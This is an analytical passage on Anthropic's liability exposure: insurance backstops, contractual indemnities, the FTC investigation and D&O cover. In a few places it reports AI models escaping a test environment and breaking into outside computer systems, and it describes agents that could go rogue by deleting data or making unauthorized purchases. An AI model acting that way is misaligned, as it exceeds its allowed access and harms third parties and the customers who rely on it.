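Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants without protection from ruinous claims. Insurers could offer only $60 million per plant. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy the available insurance, added $500 million of government cover, and limited total liability to the sum of the two. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with money from the industry. The law now runs until 2065.

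After an accident at a large reactor, compensation comes from three sources in turn:

1. The plant's private liability insurance pays the first $500 million.
2. The owners of all the country's large reactors then contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, including a surcharge for legal costs. With about 95 reactors, this raises nearly $16 billion.
3. If that is not enough, Congress has promised to consider how to compensate the remaining victims. It has not set any money aside.

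The second payment is called a retrospective premium because the owners pay it only after an accident. The basic charge is limited to about $25 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount could take more than six years.

In a serious accident, operators also give up most of their legal defenses, so victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless. The insurance covers suppliers and contractors as well as the operator, so victims do not need to work out which company's part failed. In exchange, nobody in the industry owes more than the scheme provides.

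| Who pays for a $30 billion loss | AI company with a $1 billion tower | Nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| The company responsible | $29 billion | about $0.2 billion for each of its reactors |
| The rest of the industry | nothing | most of nearly $16 billion |
| Still to be found | nothing, if the company is solvent | almost $14 billion |

The nuclear scheme has never had to pay for a loss on this scale. The insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979. A bill like Fukushima's would be about three times the money in the first two layers.

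### How the terrorism backstop works

The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers more than $30 billion. Reinsurers then largely stopped covering terrorism, insurers began to exclude it, and some construction projects could not get loans because they lacked terrorism coverage. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which it has renewed several times, most recently in 2019, when it extended the act through 2027.

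The law requires insurers to offer terrorism cover with many kinds of commercial insurance. Federal money becomes available if the Treasury secretary certifies an attack as an act of terrorism and insured losses across the industry pass $200 million. Each insurer pays its own claims up to a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums for the relevant business in the previous year. Above that, the government pays 80% and the insurer pays 20%, until total losses for the year reach $100 billion. Neither has to pay for losses beyond that point.

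For example, an insurer with $1 billion in premiums has a $200 million deductible. If it receives $700 million in claims, it pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The government pays the other $400 million. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection, but the Treasury must recover some or all of its money through a surcharge on commercial insurance customers after all but the largest attacks.

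The backstop could help with an AI catastrophe only in limited circumstances. A terrorist group's use of an AI model to attack a power grid might meet the legal definition of terrorism, which requires an attempt to coerce the public or the government. Accidents and most crimes committed for money would not. The program also excludes most professional liability insurance, one of the main kinds a software company would use for claims over a faulty product.

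### Proposals for AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI and insurance, proposed adapting the nuclear rules to AI. Developers of the most advanced models would be solely liable for catastrophes, even if they had not been careless. Their liability would be capped, and they would have to buy insurance. Trout expects insurers with their own money at stake to study how accidents might happen, monitor their customers and lobby for stricter rules, as they have with nuclear power.

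The nuclear pool also gives each operator a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. After Three Mile Island, the operators founded an institute that inspects plants and compares their performance. AI developers might do the same if they had to pay for one another's accidents. But there are far fewer leading AI developers than reactors, and five companies would each have to contribute about $3.2 billion to match the nuclear pool. Anthropic could easily pay that, but it might object to paying for a competitor's mistake, and it would want access to safety information that the competitor keeps secret.

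Any limit on liability is a subsidy if the company does not pay for the protection. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the subsidy from the limit on nuclear liability was worth about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1% of the cost of the reactor's electricity. Nobody can confidently make a comparable estimate for AI. If the annual chance of a $1 trillion loss above the limit is 1 in 1,000, the subsidy is worth $1 billion a year, but it is worth only $10 million a year if the chance is 1 in 100,000.

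A limit on liability can also weaken a company's incentive to be careful if the company could pay more than the limit. A developer with $1 billion could never pay $16 billion, so a $16 billion limit would not make it less careful, and requiring it to join a pool would leave victims better off. Anthropic has about $249 billion, and the same limit would protect most of that from claims. Copying the nuclear figures would therefore serve the public poorly, at least for the largest developers.

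In a second paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout tries to address the subsidy by making developers pay for government protection. They would have to join a federal program and pay fees based on their risk, so a developer that made its models safer would pay less. The fees would help fund safety research. Since there is no loss history, the government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers' own, and reward them using a scoring method designed to encourage honest answers. Experts who answer honestly could still be wrong, and errors in their estimates would make the fees too high or too low.

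In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues for liability without proof of carelessness, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages after smaller incidents that could have been far worse. The punitive damages would make a company pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, because it could not cover the losses afterward.

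In the earlier example, the company could pay only $250 billion of a $1 trillion loss. The unpaid $750 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance of arising, so its expected cost is $750 million. If the same conduct had a 10% chance of causing a smaller incident first, a court could restore the company's incentive to prevent the larger loss by adding $7.5 billion in punitive damages to that case. But a catastrophe may come without a smaller incident first, leaving no earlier case in which to award those damages. The US Supreme Court has also said that, under the Constitution, punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the smaller incident caused $100 million in harm, $7.5 billion would be 75 times as much. Legislators might be able to authorize larger awards, but they could not remove the constitutional limit.

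A federal backstop like the one for terrorism insurance would do more for the insurance market than for deterrence. If Congress required insurers to offer AI coverage and paid most of the largest claims, companies that use AI could buy protection they may struggle to find today. But insurers would have less reason to check how those customers used AI, because taxpayers would bear most of the largest losses. Charging premiums in advance would reduce the subsidy if the government could work out how much to charge.

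### Anthropic's position

In 2024, during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI, Anthropic asked legislators to remove most enforcement that would apply before any harm occurred and to focus on deterrence. Under this approach, developers would write their own safety plans. If a catastrophe followed, a court would consider the plan's quality when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

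Anthropic's proposals in October 2026 would give the government a much larger role before any harm occurs. Ghaffary (2026) reported in *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* that the company's draft federal bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and admit independent evaluators. The government could block a release that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control. On 15 October the company also wrote to Newsom that the government should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk. Rozen reported that in the same letter Anthropic opposed compulsory "kill switches" for whole models and preferred disabling a particular AI agent or cutting off a particular customer.

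These measures could make a catastrophe less likely, but none would determine who pays for one. A model could pass the federal test and still cause a loss that insurers would not cover in full. Anthropic's copyright settlement exceeded the bill's $1 billion threshold without any physical damage.

Sellers (2026) writes in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that by late November Anthropic had delayed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks on AI, and suggests that the company's position on liability "may matter most to insurers". Mandatory checks would affect liability even if Congress did not mention liability. American courts usually treat compliance with safety rules as evidence of reasonable care, though rarely as a complete defense. A developer that had passed every check would be harder to sue for negligence, and an insurer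 could charge it less. Under a rule like Trout's or Weil's, in which carelessness is irrelevant, the developer would owe compensation anyway, and passing the checks would lower its premium only if the checks made an accident less likely.

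## Uncapped promises to compensate customers

Anthropic can also owe money when somebody sues one of its customers. Sellers lists "uncapped indemnities" among the S-1's disclosures. These are promises to compensate customers with no limit on the amount, so Anthropic has to pay for any lawsuit they cover, however much the customer spent on Claude.

Anthropic's published contract for businesses gives unlimited protection against only one kind of claim and limits what Anthropic owes for almost everything else. Large customers can negotiate their own terms, so some of the promises the S-1 refers to may be broader than the standard ones.

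### What the standard contract covers

Under Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms, the company defends a business customer when a third party alleges that the customer's paid use of Claude, or Claude's output, infringes a patent, copyright, trademark or trade secret. The defense also covers claims about the data Anthropic used to train the model. Anthropic pays for the defense and for any judgment or approved settlement.

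ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms of service, summarizes the main exceptions. Customers lose the protection if they modify the output, combine it with other content or use it in a way that violates someone else's rights. The terms also exclude claims arising from material the customer gave Claude, and trademark claims over using an output in trade.

Few businesses use Claude's output unchanged. A programmer normally edits the code and adds it to a larger program. These changes don't void the whole promise, because the terms exclude a claim only to the extent that it arises from them. If Claude reproduces 200 lines of somebody's copyrighted code and the programmer renames a few variables, the claim still arises from the 200 lines. If the code infringes a patent only when it runs together with the customer's own software, Anthropic would have good grounds to refuse.

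The customer must also have followed the contract. An older version of Anthropic's business terms already required customers to obey its acceptable use policy and make reasonable efforts to ensure their users did too. A company that offers Claude to the public inside its own product therefore has to worry about how the public uses it.

For most other claims, the terms limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and rule out compensation for indirect losses such as lost profits. Neither limit applies to the indemnities. ConductAtlas' *Customer Indemnification of Anthropic* notes that customers must in turn indemnify Anthropic against claims over, for example, the data they supply.

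### A claim from start to finish

Suppose a travel company uses Claude to write city guides. A publisher sues the company, alleging that the guides copy passages from 200 of its books, and asks for $100,000 per book, or $20 million in total.

The travel company has to notify Anthropic promptly and let it run the defense. It can also hire its own lawyers at its own expense. It has to cooperate, which would probably mean handing over its prompts and drafts. Those documents help Anthropic defend the travel company, but they could also show that an exception applies. If an employee pasted in the publisher's books and asked for a close paraphrase, the travel company might have to pay the claim itself.

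If the promise does cover the claim, Anthropic decides whether to fight or settle, but it needs the customer's consent to a settlement that would make the customer pay, admit liability or change what it does. The travel company might prefer a quick settlement, while Anthropic might fight on to avoid encouraging other publishers to sue. Both Anthropic and the publisher would have legal arguments to make. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that courts have not "authoritatively resolved" how some copyright doctrines apply to training AI models.

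If Anthropic paid the full $20 million, it would recover nothing under the hypothetical insurance tower from the first section, because the loss is smaller than the $50 million retention. Even a larger claim might not be fully covered, because many liability policies restrict cover for intellectual-property claims or exclude debts that a company owes only because it promised to pay them in a contract. Insurers also usually require the company to get their approval before it agrees to a settlement. Anthropic's uncapped promise to the customer does not change the limits and exclusions in its insurance.

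### One fault, 1,000 customers

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 customers each pay Anthropic $1 million a year, and that one fault in a model leads to a $20 million claim against each of them.

| | Anthropic owes per customer | Anthropic owes in total | Customers bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability capped at one year's fees | $1 million | $1 billion | $19 billion |
| Uncapped indemnity | $20 million | $20 billion | nothing |

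The cap leaves customers with 95% of the cost without reducing the harm itself. They may have less money than Anthropic and insurance problems of their own.

A cap based on fees also gives Anthropic a rough upper limit on what all its customers could claim, since the caps add up to about what customers paid in a year. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers brought in at least $100,000 each over the 12 months to September 2026. Of these, more than 1,900 brought in over $1 million and about 250 over $10 million. Under the standard terms, their caps would come to at least $5.15 billion. The true total is probably several times higher, because Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone was about $33.2 billion.

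No similar calculation works for the uncapped promises, because nothing in the contract determines the size of the claims. If each of the 1,900 largest customers faced a $20 million claim, Anthropic would owe $38 billion, but the claims could also average $5 million or $100 million.

Anthropic could pay the $20 billion in the example out of the roughly $249 billion it had after the share sales. Earning that money back could take longer than its adjusted third-quarter results suggest, because it had an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter once all costs are counted, according to Rijo.

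The insurers' payout would depend on how they count the claims. If they treated all 1,000 as one event, they would pay the hypothetical tower's full $1 billion and Anthropic would pay the other $19 billion. If they treated each claim as a separate event with its own $50 million retention, they would pay nothing. Policies usually have a clause on when related claims count as one, and after a shared failure the parties could argue over it for years.

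The example is deliberately severe, because one fault would rarely lead to an intellectual-property claim against every customer. A bank that summarizes its own emails with Claude is unlikely to copy the same books as a travel publisher. The most plausible shared cause is the model's training data, since every customer depends on it. Even then, copyright owners have so far mostly sued AI developers rather than their customers, because one case against the developer is simpler than 1,000 against the companies that use its model.

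### Why AI companies offer uncapped protection

A business that buys an AI model can't inspect its training data, so it has no good way to judge the risk of a copyright claim. The developer knows much more and can reduce the risk, for instance by filtering out long copied passages, so it makes some sense for the developer to bear the cost. In 2023 many large companies also wanted protection from such claims before letting employees use generative AI.

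Four of the biggest suppliers announced such promises within four months.

| Company | Announced | Examples of what can cost a customer the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2023 | Turning off required filters, or using input without the right to do so |
| Google | October 2023 | Ignoring source citations or filters, or infringing on purpose |
| OpenAI | November 2023 | Ignoring safety features, or modifying the output |
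| Anthropic | December 2023 | Modifying the output, or combining it with other content |

All four companies' standard business contracts exempt these promises from the general limit on liability. Amazon advertises the protection for its own models as uncapped. Anthropic's disclosure is therefore ordinary for a company of its kind, and a large customer could get a broadly similar promise from any of Anthropic's main competitors.

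The promises differ mostly in their conditions. Microsoft requires customers who build their own applications on its Azure cloud service to take specific precautions, such as testing the application and keeping content filters on. A customer can more easily prove that it kept a filter on than that its edits did not contribute to an infringement. Anthropic's exceptions for changed and combined outputs therefore leave more room for dispute, though OpenAI has a similar one.

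AI vendors usually limit other kinds of liability. Stanford Law School published figures in 2025 from TermScout, a contract-analysis company, showing that 88% of AI vendors limited their own liability, while only 38% limited the customer's.

An uncapped promise can also be cheap on average. If the $20 billion event in the example had a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, its expected cost would be $20 million a year, or 2% of the fees from those customers. A supplier would pay that to win contracts it would otherwise lose. But nobody knows whether 1 in 1,000 is close to the real probability.

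According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in the S-1 that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to demand extra contractual protections. In large software contracts, customers often negotiate a higher liability limit for data breaches, perhaps several times their annual fees, or ask the supplier to remove the limit. A customer that spends more than $10 million a year is more likely to get such terms than one on the standard contract.

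### How the accounts treat the promise

Anthropic's potential cost from these promises could be enormous without appearing on its balance sheet. US accounting rules sort possible losses, which they call loss contingencies, by how likely they are:

- If a loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it, the company records a liability and reduces its profit.
- If a loss is reasonably possible but not probable, or is probable but impossible to estimate, the company describes it in the notes to its accounts.
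- If the chance is remote, the company usually does not have to report anything.

When the travel company in the earlier example signs its contract, nobody has sued and Anthropic would normally record no loss. Suppose the publisher then sues, and Anthropic's lawyers expect the case to cost the company between $5 million and $20 million. If no amount in that range is a better estimate than the others, accounting rules require Anthropic to record the lowest, $5 million. Anthropic would also disclose the possible extra $15 million if that was material. If the case later settled for $20 million, the remaining $15 million would reduce profit then.

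Even if the company is insured, it records the full liability in its accounts. It can record an expected insurance payment as a separate asset only if it will probably receive the money. A claim that the insurer disputes usually fails that test, so shareholders may see the whole loss long before any recovery.

The method is sensible, since companies would otherwise have to invent numbers for lawsuits that may never happen. But it also means investors can infer very little about the size of an uncapped promise from the absence of a reserve. In the 1,000-customer example, the accounts could show nothing the day before the fault was discovered and a liability of billions a few months later. Companies have another reason to say little about particular cases, because an opponent who learned how much they had set aside could treat that amount as the minimum offer.

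### When an AI agent causes the loss

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on its own, such as editing files, sending messages or buying things. Anthropic's agents can work inside a customer's systems for days at a time, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026), a Reuters report on the draft prospectus. In the draft, Anthropic warned that customers and users could bring claims if agents went rogue. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* gives deleted data and unwanted financial transactions as examples of harm that might be hard to reverse.

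The standard indemnity would not cover most such losses, because they have nothing to do with intellectual property.

| What the agent does | Who is likely to claim | Does the indemnity apply? | Contractual limit on Anthropic's liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a competitor's code into a customer's product | The competitor | Yes, unless an exception applies | None |
| Deletes the customer's database | The customer | No | Fees for the previous 12 months |
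| Breaks into an unrelated company's computers | The unrelated company | No | None, if that company sues Anthropic directly |

A customer that pays $1 million a year and loses $20 million when an agent deletes its database could therefore recover at most $1 million under the standard terms, and would have to absorb the other $19 million or claim on its own insurance. It might recover less, because the terms exclude lost profits. Another supplier may also be involved, since an agent may rely on several third-party features for one task. In its terms for schools, Anthropic disclaims responsibility for such features when a customer chooses to use them through its services.

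Anthropic told investors that its liability caps might not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims over agents' actions, according to Free Press Journal's report on the draft. A court may refuse to enforce a cap. In 2025, for example, the California Supreme Court held that companies cannot use a contract to limit damages for injuries they cause willfully, though they can generally do so for an ordinary breach of contract.

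A valid cap may still be inadequate because it binds only those who agreed to it. The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show how outsiders could be affected. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake and that the four sessions in which models got out lasted between 10 and 34 hours. The owner of a system that a model breaks into may not be a customer, and without a contract no cap applies.

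The caps matter more because it is unclear who would have to pay. Almazora writes that the public S-1 mentions possible claims for product liability, negligence, consumer protection violations and failure to warn. Anthropic also says that courts have not settled whether AI systems are products or services. If an agent is a product, someone it injures may only have to show that a defect caused the harm, but if it is a service, they usually have to show that the company was careless. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot to proceed, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned its design. But American product liability law generally covers injuries and damaged property, so it may not help a business that has only lost money.

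The draft raised two further questions, according to Free Press Journal. One is whether the law would treat AI systems like online platforms, which federal law largely protects from liability for what users post. That protection would be harder to claim for an agent that writes its own messages and takes its own actions.

The other question is whether an agent can legally bind the person or organization that uses it. Suppose a company tells an agent to order 100 laptops and it orders 10,000. Federal law allows software to make a contract if its action is legally attributable to the person to be bound, but does not settle whether the order for the extra 9,900 laptops is attributable to the company. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements and held the airline liable. That case concerned a wrong answer about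 refunds, and the chatbot's developer was not a party.

Lucas (2026), in *The AI tool Australian insurers deploy could pose "catastrophic or existential risks"*, says Anthropic has admitted that it "doesn't know who's liable when things go wrong". This is a fair, if blunt, account of Anthropic's position on agents, but it does not fit the standard intellectual-property indemnity, under which Anthropic has agreed in advance to pay.

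Regulators and legislators have started to narrow the possible answers to who is liable when AI causes harm. In September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea of agents that "break loose" and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. Free Press Journal reports that he also asked whether an innocent user should be liable for a result nobody foresaw. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop or use AI from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Neither position settles how a developer and its customer should split the cost.

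The European Union's new product liability rules go further for consumers. They apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treat software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim for injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data without proving carelessness, and companies cannot exclude or limit that liability by contract. The rules do not cover data used for professional purposes, so if an agent deletes a business's database, the business would still have to rely on its contract.

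## The Federal Trade Commission's demand

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could also take Anthropic to court over its models, and it has started collecting evidence. Anthropic disclosed in the S-1 that the agency had sent it a civil investigative demand in October 2026. The demand covers consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security, according to Almazora. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that Anthropic told investors the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

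The demand, as described in the S-1, covers more than the safety incidents that most headlines focused on, such as the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. The investigation could end in a privacy case unrelated to rogue models.

### From inquiry to testimony

The FTC began its inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The inquiry became public on 30 September, when a spokesperson told Axios that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential safety risks. Axios' *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the work had started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, so that disclosure did not prompt the inquiry, though it may have widened it.

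On 14 October the FTC sent demands for documents to Anthropic and OpenAI. A spokesperson confirmed them the next day and said the agency was gathering information about possible consumer protection violations. Most other details come from one unnamed person quoted in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). According to that person, each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for records on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to send demands to outside AI organizations and to make top executives testify. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively". *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the reports contained no statement from Anthropic.

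The demands for testimony followed on 26 October, the day Anthropic published its S-1. An FTC spokesperson told Curi that the agency had sent them to Anthropic executives and to individuals at other AI companies, but did not name those companies.

By early December the FTC had not announced a lawsuit against Anthropic or a settlement. That reveals little about the state of the inquiry, because the agency normally investigates in private and often takes more than a year.

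### How a civil investigative demand works

Journalists usually call these demands subpoenas, which work in much the same way. The FTC can use a demand to require documents, physical objects, written answers, reports or testimony under oath. The agency must describe the conduct it is investigating and name the law that may apply.

The FTC can send a demand to anyone it has reason to believe may have relevant information, including someone who is only a witness, so a demand is not a finding of wrongdoing. The outside organizations on the FTC's list may well be only witnesses. Before it sues, the agency needs reason to believe that somebody has broken the law, and the commissioners must vote to proceed.

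The FTC's 2023 demand to OpenAI shows how much such a demand can cover. According to the law firm FKKS's *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms*, the FTC asked for every advertisement or public statement about the capabilities and accuracy of OpenAI's products. It also asked for the company's disclosures about risks, its research into what consumers understood, and detailed descriptions of its marketing to businesses.

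A company that objects to a demand must first discuss it with FTC staff, who can narrow the questions or allow more time. It can then ask the commissioners to limit or cancel the demand, normally within 20 days of receiving it or by the response deadline, whichever comes first. If Anthropic received the document demand on 14 October, the 20 days ended on 3 November unless the FTC granted an extension.

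The FTC cannot punish a company for ignoring a demand and has to ask a federal judge to enforce it. The company risks contempt only if it disobeys the judge's order. But judges usually side with the agency if the inquiry is within its powers, the demand is not too vague and the material is reasonably relevant, so most companies negotiate.

Companies may not gain much by delaying their responses to a civil investigative demand (CID). In an interview for MLex's *US FTC's Ferguson warns of consequences if companies ignore subpoenas*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he did not want companies to think he would "sit there and wait for CID responses". He said he would sue a company without those responses if he already had enough evidence that it had broken the law.

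### What the FTC would have to prove

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. If a developer advertised that its AI agent never deletes a file without asking, but the company's own tests showed the agent doing so in one run out of 200, the FTC could challenge the advertisement without proving that anyone meant to mislead. The FTC may have asked for both marketing materials and incident records so that it can compare what the companies told the public with what they knew.

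A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The person whose information an Anthropic model accessed during a test could not have avoided it, but one such intrusion is weak evidence of substantial injury. The FTC can also treat small harms to many people as substantial injury. Walker cites an Axios report that the two companies and a number of security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of possible incidents at AI developers. If many of those are real, an unfairness case would be much easier to make.

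In 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He objected to holding a toolmaker responsible merely because its customers might misuse the tool. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025, when he was chairman. A case about what criminals might do with Claude would fit poorly with his position, but a case about what Anthropic's models did by themselves, or what the company said about them, would not.

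### When the FTC can seek money

The FTC can order a company to stop a practice, either through its own administrative process or by asking a federal court for an injunction. Companies that settle often accept 20 years of supervision, and some have had to destroy models. In 2021, for example, the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had built with pictures from users it had misled. An order like that could cost an AI developer far more than a fine.

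The law limits what the agency can demand. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring the medical laboratory LabMD to run a reasonable data security program, because the order did not specify what the company had to do or stop doing. An order requiring Anthropic to make its models "reasonably safe" might fail for the same reason.

For decades the FTC also used injunction cases to recover money for consumers. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), ruling that the law's injunction provision did not allow it. The agency's options now depend on what the company did and whether it was already under an order.

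| Type of case | Money the FTC can obtain |
|---|---|
| First violation of Section 5, injunction from a court | None |
| First violation of Section 5, FTC's own process | Refunds, if it then proves in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent |
| Violation of a specific FTC rule, or of certain other laws | Refunds, plus penalties if the company knew or should have known |
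| Violation of an existing FTC order | Penalties of more than $50,000 per violation |

Facebook paid nothing when it settled privacy charges with the FTC in 2012, but paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement. A penalty of that size would equal about 30% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which Rijo gives as $16.956 billion.

A first case against Anthropic under Section 5 would be more likely to end in an order than in a very large payment, but violating that order later would be expensive. For example, if the order banned misleading safety claims and the company emailed one to 100,000 customers, a court could count each email as a violation. The maximum penalty would then exceed $5 billion, though judges can set a much lower figure.

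The FTC might obtain a large payment sooner under a more specific law. In 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion in a case under a law on online subscriptions, over how it enrolled customers in Prime and made it hard to cancel. Anthropic also sells subscriptions, but nothing public suggests that the FTC is investigating how it sells them.

States can also bring consumer protection cases, and many of their laws allow penalties for a first violation. Eight states sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its document demands, according to Stanciuc.

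### The warning about selective enforcement

Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that its positions on AI safety might cause it to be "disproportionately or selectively targeted" (quoted in Political Wire, *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing*, 2026). *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the possible consequences: investigations, rules applied selectively, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for staff. The company also warned of enforcement that similar competitors might not face. It did not name President Trump, who had attacked Amodei on social media in September. It said it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy.

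Recent events partly support the warning. In February 2026 Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that in August a federal court ruled that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its First Amendment rights. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

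The FTC has cited safety risks and possible harm to consumers as reasons for its inquiry. Ferguson has said that companies should not release unsafe AI systems, but he has also accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into supporting regulation that would act as a "moat" against smaller competitors. Anthropic could cite this complaint about lobbying as evidence that the inquiry is politically motivated.

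The public evidence is weaker than Curi suggested in writing that the administration's focus on Anthropic in the investigation "appears to confirm" the company's warning. OpenAI received a document demand on the same day, and people at other companies have received demands to testify. Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted that their models broke into outside systems, so any regulator interested in such incidents would probably start with them. The FTC singled out Anthropic when it confirmed the demands for testimony, and it sent them on the day of the filing, but neither fact shows a motive. The Pentagon dispute is much better evidence of selective treatment.

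If Anthropic believed the FTC was retaliating against it, the company could ask a court to intervene before the agency brought a case. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the press, after finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's critical reporting on the social network X. The FTC appealed. The agency would find it easier to justify an inquiry into Anthropic than one into Media Matters, because Anthropic sells a product to consumers and has disclosed security failures.

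### Which insurance pays for an investigation

An investigation costs money even if the FTC never sues. Lawyers have to find and review the records, negotiate with the agency and prepare executives to testify. Insurers sometimes pay for the company's defense, depending largely on the type of policy and its wording. Executives may have personal cover for their own legal costs.

A public company's directors' and officers' insurance usually covers the company itself only for claims about its securities, so it usually would not cover the company's costs from an FTC consumer protection inquiry. Private companies can often buy broader cover. Anthropic was still private when it received the FTC's demands in October, and these policies normally apply to claims first made while they are in force. A policy from before the share sale might therefore cover costs that a newer one would not, if Anthropic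 notified the insurer in time.

The insurer may also dispute whether an investigation counts as a claim. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that Office Depot's insurer did not have to reimburse the company for responding to an SEC inquiry, partly because the policy excluded investigations of the company itself. Delaware courts, however, ruled in favor of the mortgage lender Guaranteed Rate, which had received a civil investigative demand from federal prosecutors and later settled for about $15 million. Its insurer had to pay under a policy for private companies.

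Cyber insurance often covers regulators' inquiries after a data breach, sometimes with a lower limit than the rest of the policy. It might pay for part of the FTC inquiry if the questions about privacy concerned a particular intrusion, but probably not for a dispute over advertising.

Fines are harder to insure because policies often cover them only where the law permits, and the law varies by state. California bars insurers from paying penalties or refunds that state prosecutors win under its main consumer protection laws. Even where no such ban applies, an insurer may argue that a company suffers no loss when it returns money it should never have taken.

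Liability policies generally don't cover the cost of redesigning a model, even if a regulator requires it, because it is an ordinary business expense. Suppose the inquiry cost Anthropic $30 million in legal fees and ended with an order that took $200 million of engineering work to satisfy. Under the hypothetical insurance tower from the first section, the legal fees would fall within the $50 million retention and the policies would not cover the engineering, so Anthropic would pay the full $230 million.

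## Insurance for directors and officers

Anthropic also disclosed that its directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance is getting more expensive. Sellers mentions "rising D&O costs" in a summary of the S-1 but gives no figure, and other press coverage of the filing doesn't give the premium, limit or retention either. Sellers mentions only the cost, but new public companies often add that expensive or limited cover could make it harder to recruit directors, since few people would join a board if a lawsuit could take their savings.

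### Sides A, B and C

A public company's directors and officers (D&O) policy usually has three parts. Side A pays directors and officers when the company cannot indemnify them. Side B repays the company when it does indemnify them. Side C covers the company itself when investors sue over its shares.

Suppose a company has a $300 million D&O tower with a $20 million retention that applies to Sides B and C but not to Side A.

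| Part | What happens | Insurers pay |
|---|---|---|
| Side A | The company is bankrupt, and a former director needs $10 million for lawyers and a settlement | $10 million |
| Side B | Investors sue the chief executive, and the company pays $50 million to defend and settle the case | $30 million |
| Side C | Investors sue the company over its prospectus, and it settles for $220 million | $200 million |

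All three parts normally share the same limit. A $400 million settlement between the company and investors would use up the whole tower and leave nothing for the directors. Many policies therefore pay individuals' claims first, and large companies often buy extra policies that contain only Side A.

Directors have good reason to care about this insurance. After the telecommunications company WorldCom collapsed in 2002, 12 of its former directors agreed to pay about $25 million of their own money to settle with investors.

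### What Delaware lets a company pay

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law determines when it can pay its directors' costs. If investors sue a director directly, the company can usually pay the legal fees and any settlement or judgment, as long as the director acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct served the company or at least did not harm it.

The rules are stricter for a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. The company can pay the directors' legal costs, but generally not a settlement or judgment, because it would then be paying damages to itself.

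Delaware lets a company buy insurance for losses that it could not pay directly. If directors settle a derivative suit for $100 million, the Side A insurers can pay that money to the company. In 2021, insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million to settle claims that its directors had failed to oversee the safety of the 737 MAX, two of which had crashed.

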